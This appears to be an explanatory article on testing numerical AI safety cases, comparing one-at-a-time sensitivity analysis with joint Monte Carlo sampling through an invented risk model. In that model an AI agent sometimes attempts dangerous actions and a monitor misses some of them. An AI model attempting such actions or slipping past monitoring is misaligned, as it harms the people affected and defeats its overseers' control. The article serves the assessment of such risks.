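# Joint probabilistic and one-at-a-time sensitivity analysis in safety arguments

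## Safety arguments that depend on uncertain numbers

One-at-a-time analysis and joint probabilistic analysis both test a risk estimate that rests on uncertain numbers. In one-at-a-time analysis, an analyst changes one number, keeps the others at their base values, and records how much the estimate changes. In joint probabilistic analysis, the analyst gives all the uncertain numbers a joint distribution, which describes how likely each combination of values is, and computes the resulting distribution of risk. Both methods work on any quantitative model. They matter for AI because developers have begun to argue in writing that their systems are safe enough, and such an argument can pass one test and fail the other.

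### Safety cases and thresholds

Engineers call such an argument a safety case. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) defines it, following a UK defence standard, as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific environment. The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, in response to the Windscale fire of 1957, and offshore oil, the railways and others followed after disasters of their own. The regulator sets a goal, and the operator, who knows the plant better, has to argue that the plant meets it. The operator has a good deal of freedom in how to argue this. Habli and colleagues acknowledge critics' point that there is still no robust evidence that safety cases are effective as a form of regulation.

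*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence is whatever establishes the relevant facts (such as test results or simulation output), and the argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim.

"Acceptably safe" is vague until somebody decides how much risk is acceptable. Buhl and colleagues, in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), treat "safe enough" as interchangeable with "does not pose unacceptable risk", but "unacceptable" is just as vague. A threshold removes the vagueness by specifying the level of risk that the safety case claims the system will not exceed, for example one serious incident in ten years. Lee and colleagues give a small example in which an organisation has set its limit at a risk score of 0.25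 and the system's estimated score is 0.18, so the organisation may deploy the system. That conclusion follows if 0.18 is right, but the comparison gives it little support if the same evidence would have supported a score of 0.3 almost as well.

### The risk model behind the claim

The 0.18 has to come from somewhere. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, define risk modelling as two activities that belong together: laying out the causal steps that lead from a hazard to a harm, and estimating how likely and how severe the outcome is. A risk model, in the sense used here, is the formula or simulation that carries out the estimate, and its parameters are the numbers that it needs and that analysts know only within a range. Touzet and colleagues quote a simple example from Wisakanto and colleagues:

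$$P(\text{harmful scenario}) = P(\text{capability exists}) \times P(\text{misuse} \mid \text{capability}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{misuse})$$

The vertical bar means "given that", so the middle term is the probability that somebody misuses the capability if it exists.

None of these terms is easy to measure, so analysts often have to ask experts. Touzet and colleagues describe how Murray (2025) did this for cyber attacks. Murray showed cybersecurity specialists increasingly difficult tasks that a language model could solve, then asked how likely attackers with access to such a model were to complete a given step of an attack. The model's test score is an input to the estimate, but Touzet and colleagues stress that it is not itself an estimate of risk, because it leaves out how attackers behave and what they choose to attack.

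Uncertainty in any parameter therefore weakens the top claim of the safety case. A reviewer may accept the formula above and still reject the conclusion because one term is ten times too low. The conclusion is just as wrong if all three terms are each too low by a factor of a little over two, and errors of that size would be much easier to overlook.

Touzet and colleagues criticise safety cases because their writers look for the minimum evidence needed to argue credibly that a system is safe, whereas risk modellers try to map the ways it could do harm. They cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's warning that a compelling argument can hide failures that nobody examined. They propose building the risk model separately and using its results as evidence in the safety case. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) reach a compatible view from traditional safety engineering.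 They argue that risk assessment has to underpin the safety case from early development to decommissioning, or the case becomes "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a decision.

### Several things that "uncertain" can mean

Uncertainty analysis estimates how uncertain a result is, while sensitivity analysis identifies which inputs cause that uncertainty. For example, an uncertainty analysis of a fraud model might give a 90% probability of between 200 and 900 cases next year, and a sensitivity analysis might show that one assumption about customer behaviour accounts for 70% of the variance. In their 2019 review, *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues complain that modellers routinely confuse the two. Economists in particular tend to use "sensitivity analysis" to mean a check on how robust a prediction is. The review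 tentatively traces this habit to an influential 1985 econometrics paper.

A safety case that claims risk is below a threshold needs an uncertainty analysis, which estimates how much of the plausible range of risk lies above the threshold. Sensitivity analysis helps developers decide which parameter to measure next. Saltelli and colleagues recommend doing the uncertainty analysis first where possible, because an uncertainty has to be estimated before it can be divided among its sources. Because the two terms get confused, a reader who sees "we performed a sensitivity analysis" in a safety case cannot be sure which one the developer did.

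Interaction and dependence sound similar but are largely unrelated. Two parameters interact when the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other. For example, halving the rate at which a monitor misses dangerous actions prevents many incidents if such actions are common, but hardly any if they are rare. Two parameters are dependent when learning the value of one changes what the analyst should believe about the other. For example, if a test shows that an AI system is more capable than expected, the analyst also has reason to think the monitor will miss more of what it does. Interaction comes from the formula and would be present even if every value were certain. A formula without interaction, such as a plain sum, can still have dependent inputs, because dependence comes from what the analyst knows about them.

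Risk analysts also separate epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, from aleatory uncertainty, the variation that would remain if every parameter were known. After fifty trials of a monitor, its true miss rate is still largely a guess. This uncertainty is epistemic, because another fifty thousand trials would remove most of it. Aleatory uncertainty is why a system whose true rate is exactly one incident in ten years may still have two in its first year, and no amount of testing would remove it.

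Touzet and colleagues consider the uncertainty about advanced AI to be largely epistemic. There is little historical data, outside researchers often lack access to the models, and the models themselves come out of an optimisation process that even their developers cannot read as a design. How much of this a risk estimate reveals depends on its form. Touzet and colleagues borrow a ladder of levels from the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell (1996):

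- At level 3 the analyst gives a single best estimate.
- At level 4 she draws one curve that gives the probability of each amount of damage or more, but the curve merges chance and ignorance so that a reader cannot pull them apart.
- At level 5 she draws a family of curves, and the distance between them represents how much the experts or the data sources disagree.

The 0.18 in the example from Lee and colleagues is a level 3 number.

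### Numbers in AI safety cases in 2025 and 2026

Few AI safety cases get even that far. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies collected up to August 2025, some of them about safety cases in general. The typical safety case used test results to support a conditional claim that the system was safe within certain limits of use. Claims that a system was "no worse than" some comparator were also common, often without a quantitative threshold or any account of how safe the comparator was. Model-based evidence, which covers probabilistic models and simulations of harm, is one of the seven families of evidence in their classification, and they list about twenty studies as clear examples. They want such evidence to include transparent assumptions, calibration against real data and a sensitivity analysis of the parameters.

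Developers' own published assessments have mostly stated risk in words. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed a pilot report in which the developer Anthropic judged the risk of sabotage by two of its Claude models to be "very low but not negligible". METR (2026) reviewed the argument in Anthropic's February 2026 report that catastrophic risk from models automating research and development was "very low". According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on Anthropic's report of that month, the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's report also rated the risk from automated research and development as "low". International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds AI* quotes the company as "less confident in this assessment" than before. These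 ratings show the direction of each change but not its size, or how likely Anthropic now thinks it is that the true risk is worse than "low".

Thresholds are also often stated in words. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer whose "high" and "moderate" levels depend on a model's "uplift", meaning how much it adds to what a malicious person could do without it. The use of safety cases is also spreading from releasing models to training them. In late September 2026, the blogger thezvi reported in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that OpenAI had set out how it would make a safety case for training new models.

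Safety arguments are usually verbal, but some use numbers. Clymer and colleagues sketch a safety case for misuse safeguards that produces an overall numerical estimate of risk. Other researchers assign probabilities to the claims in an argument. These probabilities measure confidence in the argument rather than the amount of harm. Wisakanto and colleagues prefer broad bands of likelihood to exact probabilities, arguing that there is too little data on novel and rare events to be more precise.

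Touzet and colleagues argue that numbers are worth using even when they are this poor, because they let people compare scenarios, find the step at which AI adds most to the danger and attach a confidence level to each estimate. They also concede that people give figures too much weight, especially precise-looking ones, and that a quantitative estimate is no better than its assumptions. That is a fair concession, though it applies more to a single figure than to a range. A verbal rating such as "low" also stands for a range, but one that the reader cannot inspect.

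### A worked model

The model below is invented. It describes no real system and its values come from no measurement; they are round so that anyone can check the arithmetic. A developer runs an AI agent on a large number of tasks. In a tiny share of them the agent attempts something dangerous. Monitoring stops most of these attempts, and of those that it fails to stop, only some succeed. The number of serious incidents to expect in a year is

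$$R = n \times a \times s \times u$$

| Parameter | Meaning | 5th percentile | Base value (median) | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $n$ | tasks a year (scale of deployment) | $2 \times 10^7$ | $10^8$ | $5 \times 10^8$ |
| $a$ | share of tasks with a dangerous attempt | $2 \times 10^{-8}$ | $10^{-7}$ | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| $s$ | chance that an unstopped attempt succeeds (capability) | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
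| $u$ | miss rate of the monitoring | 0.004 | 0.02 | 0.1 |

At the base values, ten of the hundred million tasks each year involve dangerous attempts. Monitoring misses 2% of these attempts, which leaves 0.2 unstopped attempts a year, and one in twenty of those succeeds. This gives $R = 0.01$, or one serious incident a century. The claim in the safety case is that $R$ stays below 0.1, or one incident a decade, so the base result is a tenth of the threshold.

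$R$ is a long-run average, so the number of incidents in any particular year would vary by chance even if the developer knew $R$ exactly. The ranges in the table instead represent epistemic uncertainty, which means that each parameter has one true value but the developer does not know it.

A percentile marks a position in such a range. The analyst thinks there is a 5% chance that the true value is below the 5th percentile, a 5% chance that it is above the 95th, and a 90% chance that it is between them. The median is the 50th percentile, so the true value is equally likely to be above or below it. For every parameter in the model, the 5th percentile is a fifth of the median and the 95th is five times the median.

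Each parameter has a lognormal distribution, which means that its logarithm has a normal distribution. The true value is therefore as likely to be more than three times the median as to be less than a third of it. A lognormal quantity is never negative and has a long tail of high values, so the distribution suits a number that an analyst knows only to within some factor. The 95th percentile of a normal distribution lies 1.645 standard deviations above the median. Here the 95th percentile of each parameter is five times its median, so the standard deviation of the logarithm is $\ln 5 / 1.645 = 0.978$. The basic model also treats the four parameters as independent, so learning the value of one would not change the developer's estimates of the others.

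The lognormal has no upper limit, but $a$, $s$ and $u$ are a share and two probabilities, so they cannot exceed 1. For $a$ the problem is purely theoretical, but a random draw of $s$ exceeds 1 about once in 900 times, and a draw of $u$ about once in 30,000. The analyst has to cap these draws at 1 before running the model.

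## Varying one assumption at a time

One-at-a-time analysis starts from a base case, the analyst's best single guess for every parameter. She chooses a low and a high value for each parameter and runs the risk model at each of them, with every other parameter at its base value. Including the base case, $k$ parameters take $2k + 1$ runs, so the worked model needs nine. *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026), a review of work on valuing investments that a firm can postpone or abandon, describes this as the simplest and most common kind of sensitivity analysis, and says that most researchers outside the specialism understand the term to mean only this.

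Analysts usually present the results as a tornado diagram. *A Primer on Spreadsheet Analytics* (2008) explains how to make one. Each parameter gets a horizontal bar that runs from the result at the parameter's low value to the result at its high value. The analyst sorts the bars by length, with the longest at the top, and draws a vertical line at the base result. The parameters at the top are the ones that deserve attention.

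Analysts choose the low and high values by judgement. YHEC's *Tornado diagram* (2016), a definition from health economics, calls for "plausible but extreme values", which analysts can interpret very differently. A parameter can rank lower on the chart simply because whoever set its range was more confident than whoever set the others.

A bar also shows the risk only at its two ends, so it cannot show whether the risk rises steadily between them or jumps near the top. A spider diagram plots the result against the percentage change in each parameter at more than two points, so any curve is visible. Eschenbach (1992), in *Spiderplots versus Tornado Diagrams for Sensitivity Analysis*, advised using both in many cases, because a tornado diagram can summarise many variables and a spider diagram gives more detail about a few.

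For a safety case, a parameter's break-even value is often more useful than the length of its bar in a tornado diagram. The claim starts to fail at this value when everything else stays at its base value. Decision-analysis software can mark it on the chart. TreeAge's *Tornado diagrams outputs* describes it as the point on a bar where the preferred option changes.

### The worked model under single and paired changes

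The base result of the worked model is $R = 0.01$ serious incidents a year, against a threshold of 0.1.

| Parameter | $R$ at low value | $R$ at high value | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $n$, tasks a year | 0.002 | 0.05 | $10^9$ |
| $a$, share with a dangerous attempt | 0.002 | 0.05 | $10^{-6}$ |
| $s$, chance that an unstopped attempt succeeds | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| $u$, miss rate | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.2 |

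The four bars in the tornado diagram are equally long, because the formula multiplies the parameters and every range runs from a fifth of the base value to five times the base value. The diagram therefore does not rank the parameters. The claim survives all four tests, and $R$ never exceeds half the threshold. The break-even values also look reassuring. For example, monitoring would have to miss one attempt in five for $R$ to reach the threshold, and the developer's best guess is one in fifty. Under the model's distributions, each parameter has just under a 1% chance of exceeding its break-even value.

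Raising any of the six pairs of parameters to five times their base values gives $R = 0.01 \times 5 \times 5 = 0.25$, which is two and a half times the threshold. The claim already fails when two parameters are at 3.2 times their base values.

The pairs also change what the break-even values mean. If $s$ is 0.25 instead of 0.05, the break-even miss rate falls from 0.2 to 0.04. Suppose the developer has staged fifty dangerous attempts and the monitor missed one. If the true miss rate were 0.2, the chance of at most one miss would be about 1 in 5,000, so the test is strong evidence against a miss rate that high. If it were 0.04, the chance would be 40%. The fifty trials therefore strongly support the safety claim if the agent is as weak as the developer thinks, but barely support it if the agent is five times more capable.

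*Global Sensitivity and Domain-Selective Testing for Functional-Valued Responses* (2020), a paper on climate-economy models, uses indices that split such an increase between two scenarios into individual effects and interactions. Raising either parameter alone adds 0.04. Raising both adds 0.24, of which 0.16, or two thirds, is due to interaction. If the two effects had been additive, $R$ would have been 0.09 and the claim would still have held.

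### When single changes are enough

In an additive model, the result is a sum of terms and each parameter appears in only one of them. Changing one parameter therefore has the same effect whatever the values of the others, so an analyst who has measured each effect once can add them to work out any combination. Saltelli and colleagues are stricter and call one-at-a-time analysis valid only for linear models. They include derivatives at the base case in the method, and a derivative is misleading wherever the model curves. The effects of full low-to-high changes still add up correctly in a curved additive model.

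Even in an additive model, passing the test for each assumption separately does not prove that the claim holds, because an analyst must still add the effects. If each high value in the worked model added 0.04 regardless of the others, any two together would give 0.09, but three would give 0.13.

A product is almost as easy to handle as a sum if the analyst knows that it is a product. She can report that each high value multiplies the risk by five, instead of reporting that it adds 0.04, so readers can work out that two of them multiply it by 25. The single changes in the worked model are therefore enough to predict which pairs fail, but four separate passes do not show that the whole claim passes. When the risk model is a long simulation instead of a visible formula, nobody knows in advance whether to add the effects, multiply them or combine them in some other way.

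One-at-a-time analysis is also enough when a reviewer is looking for a single assumption that could defeat the claim. If the high value of $u$ were 0.25, that change alone would give $R = 0.125$. The reviewer could then reject the claim without distributions or sampling, although a pass would not be enough to accept it.

The method does worst on models that contain a threshold. Suppose human reviewers can check 1,000 alarms a day and currently receive 400. Doubling either the number of tasks or the number of alarms per task produces 800 alarms, which the reviewers can still check. Doubling both produces 1,600, and 600 go unchecked. The tornado diagram would show neither parameter affecting the number of unchecked alarms, so the analyst might well stop studying them. In UABDivulga's *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016), Andrea Saltelli gives the example of a chemical reaction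 that becomes explosive only for particular combinations of inputs. UMass Amherst's lecture slides *Experimental Design for Simulation* describe a simulated game of capture the flag in which changing one factor at a time suggests that neither speed nor stealth matters, because the effect comes from their interaction.

A poorly chosen base case can mislead too. The four tests of the worked model amount to one test, because each passes exactly when the base result is below 0.02, a fifth of the threshold. If all four base values were 20% higher, the base result would be about 0.021, each high value would give about 0.104, and the claim would fail every test. An error of 20% is small for values that the developer knows only to within a factor of five. EPIX Analytics, which documents a widely used tornado tool, recommends running the tool with more than one base case.

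### The geometric argument

Saltelli and Annoni (2010), in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, offered modellers a geometric proof that the method is inefficient, which they hoped would be "possibly definitive". Rescale every parameter so that its range has length 1. The possible combinations of values then fill a square if there are two parameters, a cube if there are three, and a higher-dimensional cube if there are more. The base case is at the centre. Moving one parameter to the end of its range leads to the middle of a face, half a unit from the centre, and never to a corner. All the one-at-a-time points therefore lie within a ball that just fits inside the cube. The ball's share of the volume is

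$$\frac{\pi^{k/2}}{2^k\,\Gamma(k/2+1)}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The share is 0.79 for two parameters, 0.31 for four and 0.0025 for ten. With ten parameters, as Saltelli and colleagues put it in their 2019 review, the method leaves over 99.75% of the space unexplored.

Even that figure is generous, because the points lie only on a cross formed by the axes and do not fill the ball. *Time-dependent global sensitivity analysis of the Doyle-Fuller-Newman model* (2025), a study of a battery model, calls 0.0025 "a very generous upper bound" for this reason. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) applies the argument to cosmology, where claims that the universe is fine-tuned for life typically rest on varying one of 31 physical parameters at a time.

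The unexplored volume doesn't matter in an additive model, since the analyst can calculate the result in every corner without running the model there. It also matters less when most parameters have little effect, which Yu and Joseph (2026) say in *Space-Filling One-Factor-At-A-Time Designs* is the case in almost all systems. If only two of ten parameters affect the risk, the relevant share is 0.79 rather than 0.0025. But the analyst would have to know which two, and the capture-the-flag example shows how one-at-a-time analysis can get that wrong.

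In the worked model, failures inside the ball are a bigger problem than those in the corners. Raising all four parameters by 80% multiplies the risk by about 10.5, so $R$ is 0.105 and the claim fails. On logarithmic axes, which suit ranges this wide, this point is less than three quarters of the way from the centre to the surface of the ball. One-at-a-time analysis misses this point because it only tests points on the axes.

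On logarithmic axes the worked model is a plain sum, so if the claim holds at the eight tested end points, it must also hold everywhere in the solid that has those points as its corners. For four parameters, this solid takes up 1/24 of the cube. For ten, it would take up $1/10!$, or about one part in 3.6 million. The claim may also hold in much of the remaining space, but the single tests do not establish that.

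### How common the method is

In a 2019 review, Saltelli and colleagues measured how often researchers rely on the method. They searched Scopus for journal articles from 2012 to 2017 that mentioned sensitivity analysis, models and uncertainty in the title, abstract or keywords, and found about 6,000. They took the twenty most cited in each of 19 fields, because other researchers tend to copy highly cited papers. After removing duplicates, they read 324 papers and kept 280. Most of those they dropped contained no sensitivity or uncertainty analysis, or studied only one input.

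Of the 280 papers, 34% used one-at-a-time sensitivity analysis and 41% used a global method, in which the analyst varies parameters together or repeats the one-at-a-time changes from many starting points. The other 25% had no sensitivity analysis or an unclear one. The models were clearly nonlinear in 61% of papers and clearly linear in only 7%.

The review also gives other totals, but the 34% is the easiest to interpret. The abstract says that 42% of the papers failed to explore the space properly. That figure matches the totals in the annex, which leave out unclear cases and count a paper once for every field it belongs to. The conclusion says that "up to 65%" of the papers used inadequate methods, and that the share is still over 20% if every model of unclear form was linear. Saltelli's piece for UABDivulga had given a much higher figure of 96% for 2014. It came from a search for the names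 of global methods, without reading the papers. Saltelli and colleagues accept that such a search probably undercounts global analyses, because it misses simple ones such as scatterplots.

In medical papers, researchers often combined the two approaches. They ran a Monte Carlo simulation to find the uncertainty in the result, then drew a tornado diagram to rank the inputs. Saltelli and colleagues suspect that these researchers did not realise they could have ranked the inputs with scatterplots from the same simulation.

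The reviewers graded methods and did not rerun the models. They reported how many influential papers used a method that could give misleading results, but did not estimate how many of those papers reached a wrong conclusion.

### The case for the simple method

Some of the reasons Saltelli and colleagues give for the method's popularity are good. If only one input has changed, any change in the result must come from that input. Changing many inputs at once also makes a model more likely to crash, although they point out that this is a good way to find bugs.

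Transparency matters more in a safety case than in a research paper, because the reader may be a regulator who disagrees with the developer. A regulator who thinks the miss rate is 0.08 can put that number into the worked model and get $R = 0.04$ within a minute. To dispute a joint simulation, she may have to argue about whether the parameters are independent and about the shapes of four distributions, which the developer may have had little basis for choosing. One-at-a-time analysis needs only a range for each parameter.

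Without a distribution, a range does not show how likely its high end is. Readers have to supply that probability themselves, and two readers of the same tornado diagram can assume quite different ones. Saltelli and colleagues, drawing on the economist Edward Leamer, also mention a less respectable reason for avoiding global methods: an honest treatment of all the uncertainty may produce a range of results so wide that the client does not want to see it. Modellers may then be tempted to "massage" the inputs. One-at-a-time analysis does not prevent this, since a developer can shorten the bar for the miss rate by narrowing its range.

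A reviewer can catch much of what one-at-a-time testing misses by also varying parameters in pairs, or by setting every parameter to its worst value at once. Testing pairs is manageable in a small model, since four parameters have only six pairs. But ten parameters have 45 pairs and 120 triples, and each run of a large simulation may take hours.

### Repeating the steps from many starting points

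The Morris method keeps the single steps but takes them from many different places. Morris introduced it in 1991 in *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments*. The analyst rescales each parameter to run from 0 to 1, picks a random starting point $\mathbf{x}$ on a grid, and moves each parameter in turn by a fixed step $\Delta$. The elementary effect of parameter $i$ is the change in the result divided by the step:

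$$e_i(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{R(x_1, \dots, x_i + \Delta, \dots, x_k) - R(\mathbf{x})}{\Delta}$$

She repeats this from $r$ starting points and calculates two summaries for each parameter:

$$\mu_i^* = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{j=1}^{r} \left|e_{i(j)}\right| \qquad \sigma_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{r-1}\sum_{j=1}^{r}\left(e_{i(j)} - \mu_i\right)^2}$$

Here $e_{i(j)}$ is the effect measured from starting point $j$, and $\mu_i$ is the average of the effects. The average of their absolute values, $\mu_i^*$, shows how much the parameter matters. Without absolute values, increases and decreases in risk could cancel out. The standard deviation, $\sigma_i$, shows how much the effect varies between starting points. If it is zero, the parameter has the same effect at every starting point, as in a linear model.

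In the worked model, raising the miss rate by 0.01 adds 0.005 incidents a year when the other three parameters are at their base values. The same step adds 0.625 when all three are at their high values and 0.00004 when all three are at their low values. An analyst who started only from the base case would see only the first of these effects. A few random starting points would be enough to show that the effect varies enormously.

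A large $\sigma_i$ may mean that the parameter interacts with others or that the result curves as that parameter rises. *Design of Experiments for Screening* (2015) stresses that these statistics cannot distinguish between the two. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) nevertheless applies the method to a model with 44 runs and concludes from a high average and a high spread that one input is involved in an interaction. Curvature could produce the same pattern. In the worked model, $R$ is linear in each parameter when the others are fixed, so only interaction can make the effect vary.

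The method's main attraction is that it needs few runs. Each starting point takes $k + 1$ runs, and according to *The Uranie platform* (2018) analysts usually use five to ten starting points, which means 25 to 50 runs for the worked model. A variance-based analysis, which divides the variance of the result among the inputs, needs far more. *Application of sensitivity analysis in building energy simulations* (2012) estimates at least 14,000 runs for a model with 12 inputs, about a hundred times as many as the Morris method.

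*From screening to quantitative sensitivity analysis* (2011) presents repeating single steps from different starting points as an improvement that takes little extra computation for modellers who like changing one factor at a time. They can begin with a few starting points and add more later if they want a variance-based index. In *Is it possible to improve existing sample-based algorithm* (2017), Lo Piano, Ferretti and colleagues prefer such an index even for a first screening, because it relies on fewer assumptions.

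Random starting points can also leave large gaps in the input space. Yu and Joseph note that an earlier remedy, which spreads the points as far apart as possible, pushes them towards the edges and leaves the interior empty. Their design fills the space more evenly while still changing one factor at a time. This is useful when each run takes a lot of computing time and the analyst has to launch all the runs in one batch. It makes little difference for a formula like the worked model, which a laptop can evaluate millions of times a second.

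*Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020) describes the output of the Morris method as only "semi-quantitative", so analysts mostly use it to decide which parameters they can ignore. In the worked model, it would show that the effect of the miss rate depends heavily on the other three parameters, but would not give the probability that $R$ is above 0.1.

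## Sampling all the uncertain parameters together

Joint probabilistic analysis estimates the exceedance probability, which the Morris method cannot do. This is the probability, given the analyst's uncertainty, that the true risk is above the threshold of 0.1. A computer runs the risk model thousands of times, each time drawing a new value for every parameter from its distribution. The estimate is the share of runs in which $R$ is above 0.1.

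Most analysts do this by Monte Carlo simulation. *Risk Assessment Guidance for Superfund* (2001), a US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) manual for assessing hazardous waste sites, traces the technique to 1946, when Stanislaw Ulam used it at Los Alamos during early work on the hydrogen bomb.

### The Monte Carlo procedure

1. Choose a distribution for each parameter and decide how the parameters depend on one another. In the worked model all four are lognormal and independent.
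2. Draw one value for every parameter. For a lognormal parameter, the computer draws a number $z$ from the standard normal distribution and calculates the median times $e^{0.978z}$. It replaces any value of $s$ or $u$ above 1 with 1.
3. Run the risk model on this set of values and record $R$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 10,000.
5. Summarise the results. Their average estimates the mean risk. If the computer sorts them from lowest to highest, the 9,500th estimates the 95th percentile. The share above 0.1 estimates the exceedance probability.

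One draw might have 150 million tasks a year, a dangerous attempt in 3 of every 10 million, a 9% chance that an unstopped attempt succeeds and a miss rate of 4%. This gives $R = 0.162$, which is over the threshold, although every parameter is no more than three times its median and well inside its 90% range.

The cap in step 2 follows EPA's general rule that every draw should be a plausible combination of values, which may mean cutting off the ends of a distribution. In the worked model, the cap lowers the mean by about half a per cent and hardly affects the exceedance probability, so the calculations below ignore it.

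EPA also suggests picturing each draw as one person and the whole simulation as a population, because its distributions often describe differences between people. In one example, about half of Americans drink more than a litre of tap water a day and a tenth drink more than two. If 5% of the draws in such a simulation are above a limit, about one exposed person in twenty is above it. In the worked model, by contrast, the draws are different guesses about a single system. The safety claim is either true or false for that system, and if 5% of the draws are above the threshold, the developer thinks there is a 5% chance that the claim is false.

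The procedure works for AI risk models that resemble the worked example. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) combine the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. They ask experts for a most likely value and a confidence interval for each factor, fit distributions to the answers and sample from them.

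### The exact results for the worked model

Nobody needs a simulation for the worked model, because the answers have a closed form. This makes it a useful check on any code that an analyst writes. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\ln R = \ln n + \ln a + \ln s + \ln u$$

Each term has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.978. A sum of independent normal quantities is also normal, and its variance is the sum of their variances. The standard deviation of $\ln R$ is therefore

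$$\sigma_R = \sqrt{4 \times 0.978^2} = 2 \times 0.978 = 1.957$$

So $R$ is lognormal, with a median equal to the product of the four medians, which is 0.01. The other results follow from the standard formulas for a lognormal distribution, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal quantity is below $z$:

$$\text{mean} = 0.01 \times e^{\sigma_R^2/2} = 0.068$$

$$\text{95th percentile} = 0.01 \times e^{1.645\,\sigma_R} = 0.01 \times 5^2 = 0.25$$

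$$P(R > 0.1) = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln 10}{\sigma_R}\right) = 1 - \Phi(1.177) = 0.12$$

The claim has a 12% chance of being false, even though it seemed to have a tenfold margin and survived all four single changes. The true risk has a 21% chance of being above 0.05, the highest result in the one-at-a-time tests.

The 95th percentile of $R$ is 25 times its median, whereas the 95th percentile of each parameter is only five times its median. The factor for $R$ is far below $5^4 = 625$ because high values of some parameters usually coincide with ordinary or low values of others. This assumes that the parameters are independent. If they tended to be high together, $R$ would be more spread out. Touzet and colleagues complain that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependence.

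### How many draws are enough

A simulation only approximates these exact values, and a second simulation with different random numbers would give slightly different ones. For the exceedance probability $p$, each draw is either above the threshold or not, so the standard error with $N$ draws is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.12 \times 0.88}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.003$$

With 10,000 draws, then, the simulated probability will usually be within about 0.3 percentage points of the true 12%. For the mean, the standard error as a share of the mean is

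$$\sqrt{\frac{e^{\sigma_R^2} - 1}{N}} = \frac{6.7}{100} \approx 7\%$$

The mean converges slowly because rare, very large draws contribute so much to it. On average, the highest 1% of draws contribute 36% of the mean, and the highest ten out of 10,000 contribute 13%. In half of all simulations with 10,000 draws, the largest draw is above 17 incidents a year, which alone adds at least 0.0017 to the average, or 2.5% of the true mean. The number of such draws varies by chance, and a small simulation usually contains too few, so it is more likely to underestimate the mean than to overestimate it. Chance affects the exceedance probability less because a draw of 17 counts no more towards it than a draw of 0.11.

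Halving the standard error takes four times as many draws. Reducing it to 1% of the value being estimated takes about 74,000 draws for the exceedance probability and 450,000 for the mean.

Percentile estimates become less stable towards the tail. With 10,000 draws from the worked model, the standard error is about 2.5% of the value for the median, 4% for the 95th percentile and 7% for the 99th. EPA sets no minimum number of draws. It advises analysts to run enough draws that the percentiles relevant to the decision stop "wobbling" when they repeat the simulation, and notes that 5,000 may be enough for the median but too few for the 95th percentile. Reporting this stability is one of EPA's eight conditions for accepting a probabilistic assessment. Insurers have the same difficulty. According to slides from the Casualty Actuarial Society (2023), simulated percentiles are very uncertain for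 reinsurance that pays out only after a large catastrophe, but converge faster for contracts in which the reinsurer takes a fixed share of every loss.

### Spreading the draws more evenly

When runs are expensive, an analyst can get more out of each one with Latin hypercube sampling. She divides each parameter's distribution into $N$ slices of equal probability, draws one value from each slice, and then pairs the values of the different parameters at random. In symbols, the value of a parameter in draw $j$ is

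$$x_j = F^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\pi(j) - v_j}{N}\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is a random ordering of the numbers from 1 to $N$, with a separate ordering for each parameter. The term $v_j$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and $F^{-1}$ converts a probability into the value at that percentile.

Ten ordinary random draws have a 35% chance of including none from the top tenth of the miss rate's distribution, whereas ten Latin hypercube draws always include exactly one. But Latin hypercube sampling does not guarantee that high values of different parameters occur in the same draw. The chance that one of the ten draws is in the top tenth for all four parameters is only one in a thousand.

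How much the method helps therefore depends on the model. In a large sample, it removes almost all the sampling error due to the parameters' separate effects but none of the error due to their interactions. Most of the variation in $R$ in the worked model comes from interactions, so with 10,000 draws the method reduces the standard error of the mean only from 6.7% to about 6.2%. It reduces the standard error of the exceedance probability more, from 0.32 to about 0.24 percentage points.

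The even spacing also makes it harder to calculate how accurate the results are, because the draws are no longer independent. Grabaskas, Denning and colleagues (2012), in *The use of latin hypercube sampling for the efficient estimation*, say that regulatory analyses have seldom used the method because analysts could not attach confidence levels to the percentiles it produced. They describe newer work that makes this possible. Adding draws later is also awkward, because the original draws already occupy every slice. Sallaberry, Helton and Hora (2006) address this problem in *Extension of Latin Hypercube Samples*.

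### What joint sampling does not change

If the parameters are independent and the risk model is their product, the mean risk equals the product of the parameters' means. The proof for two parameters $X$ and $Y$, with probability densities $f$ and $g$, takes one line. Independence means that the density of any pair of values is $f(x)\,g(y)$, so the double integral separates:

$$E[XY] = \iint xy\,f(x)\,g(y)\,dx\,dy = \int x f(x)\,dx \int y g(y)\,dy = E[X]\,E[Y]$$

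Applying the same step again covers three parameters, then four.

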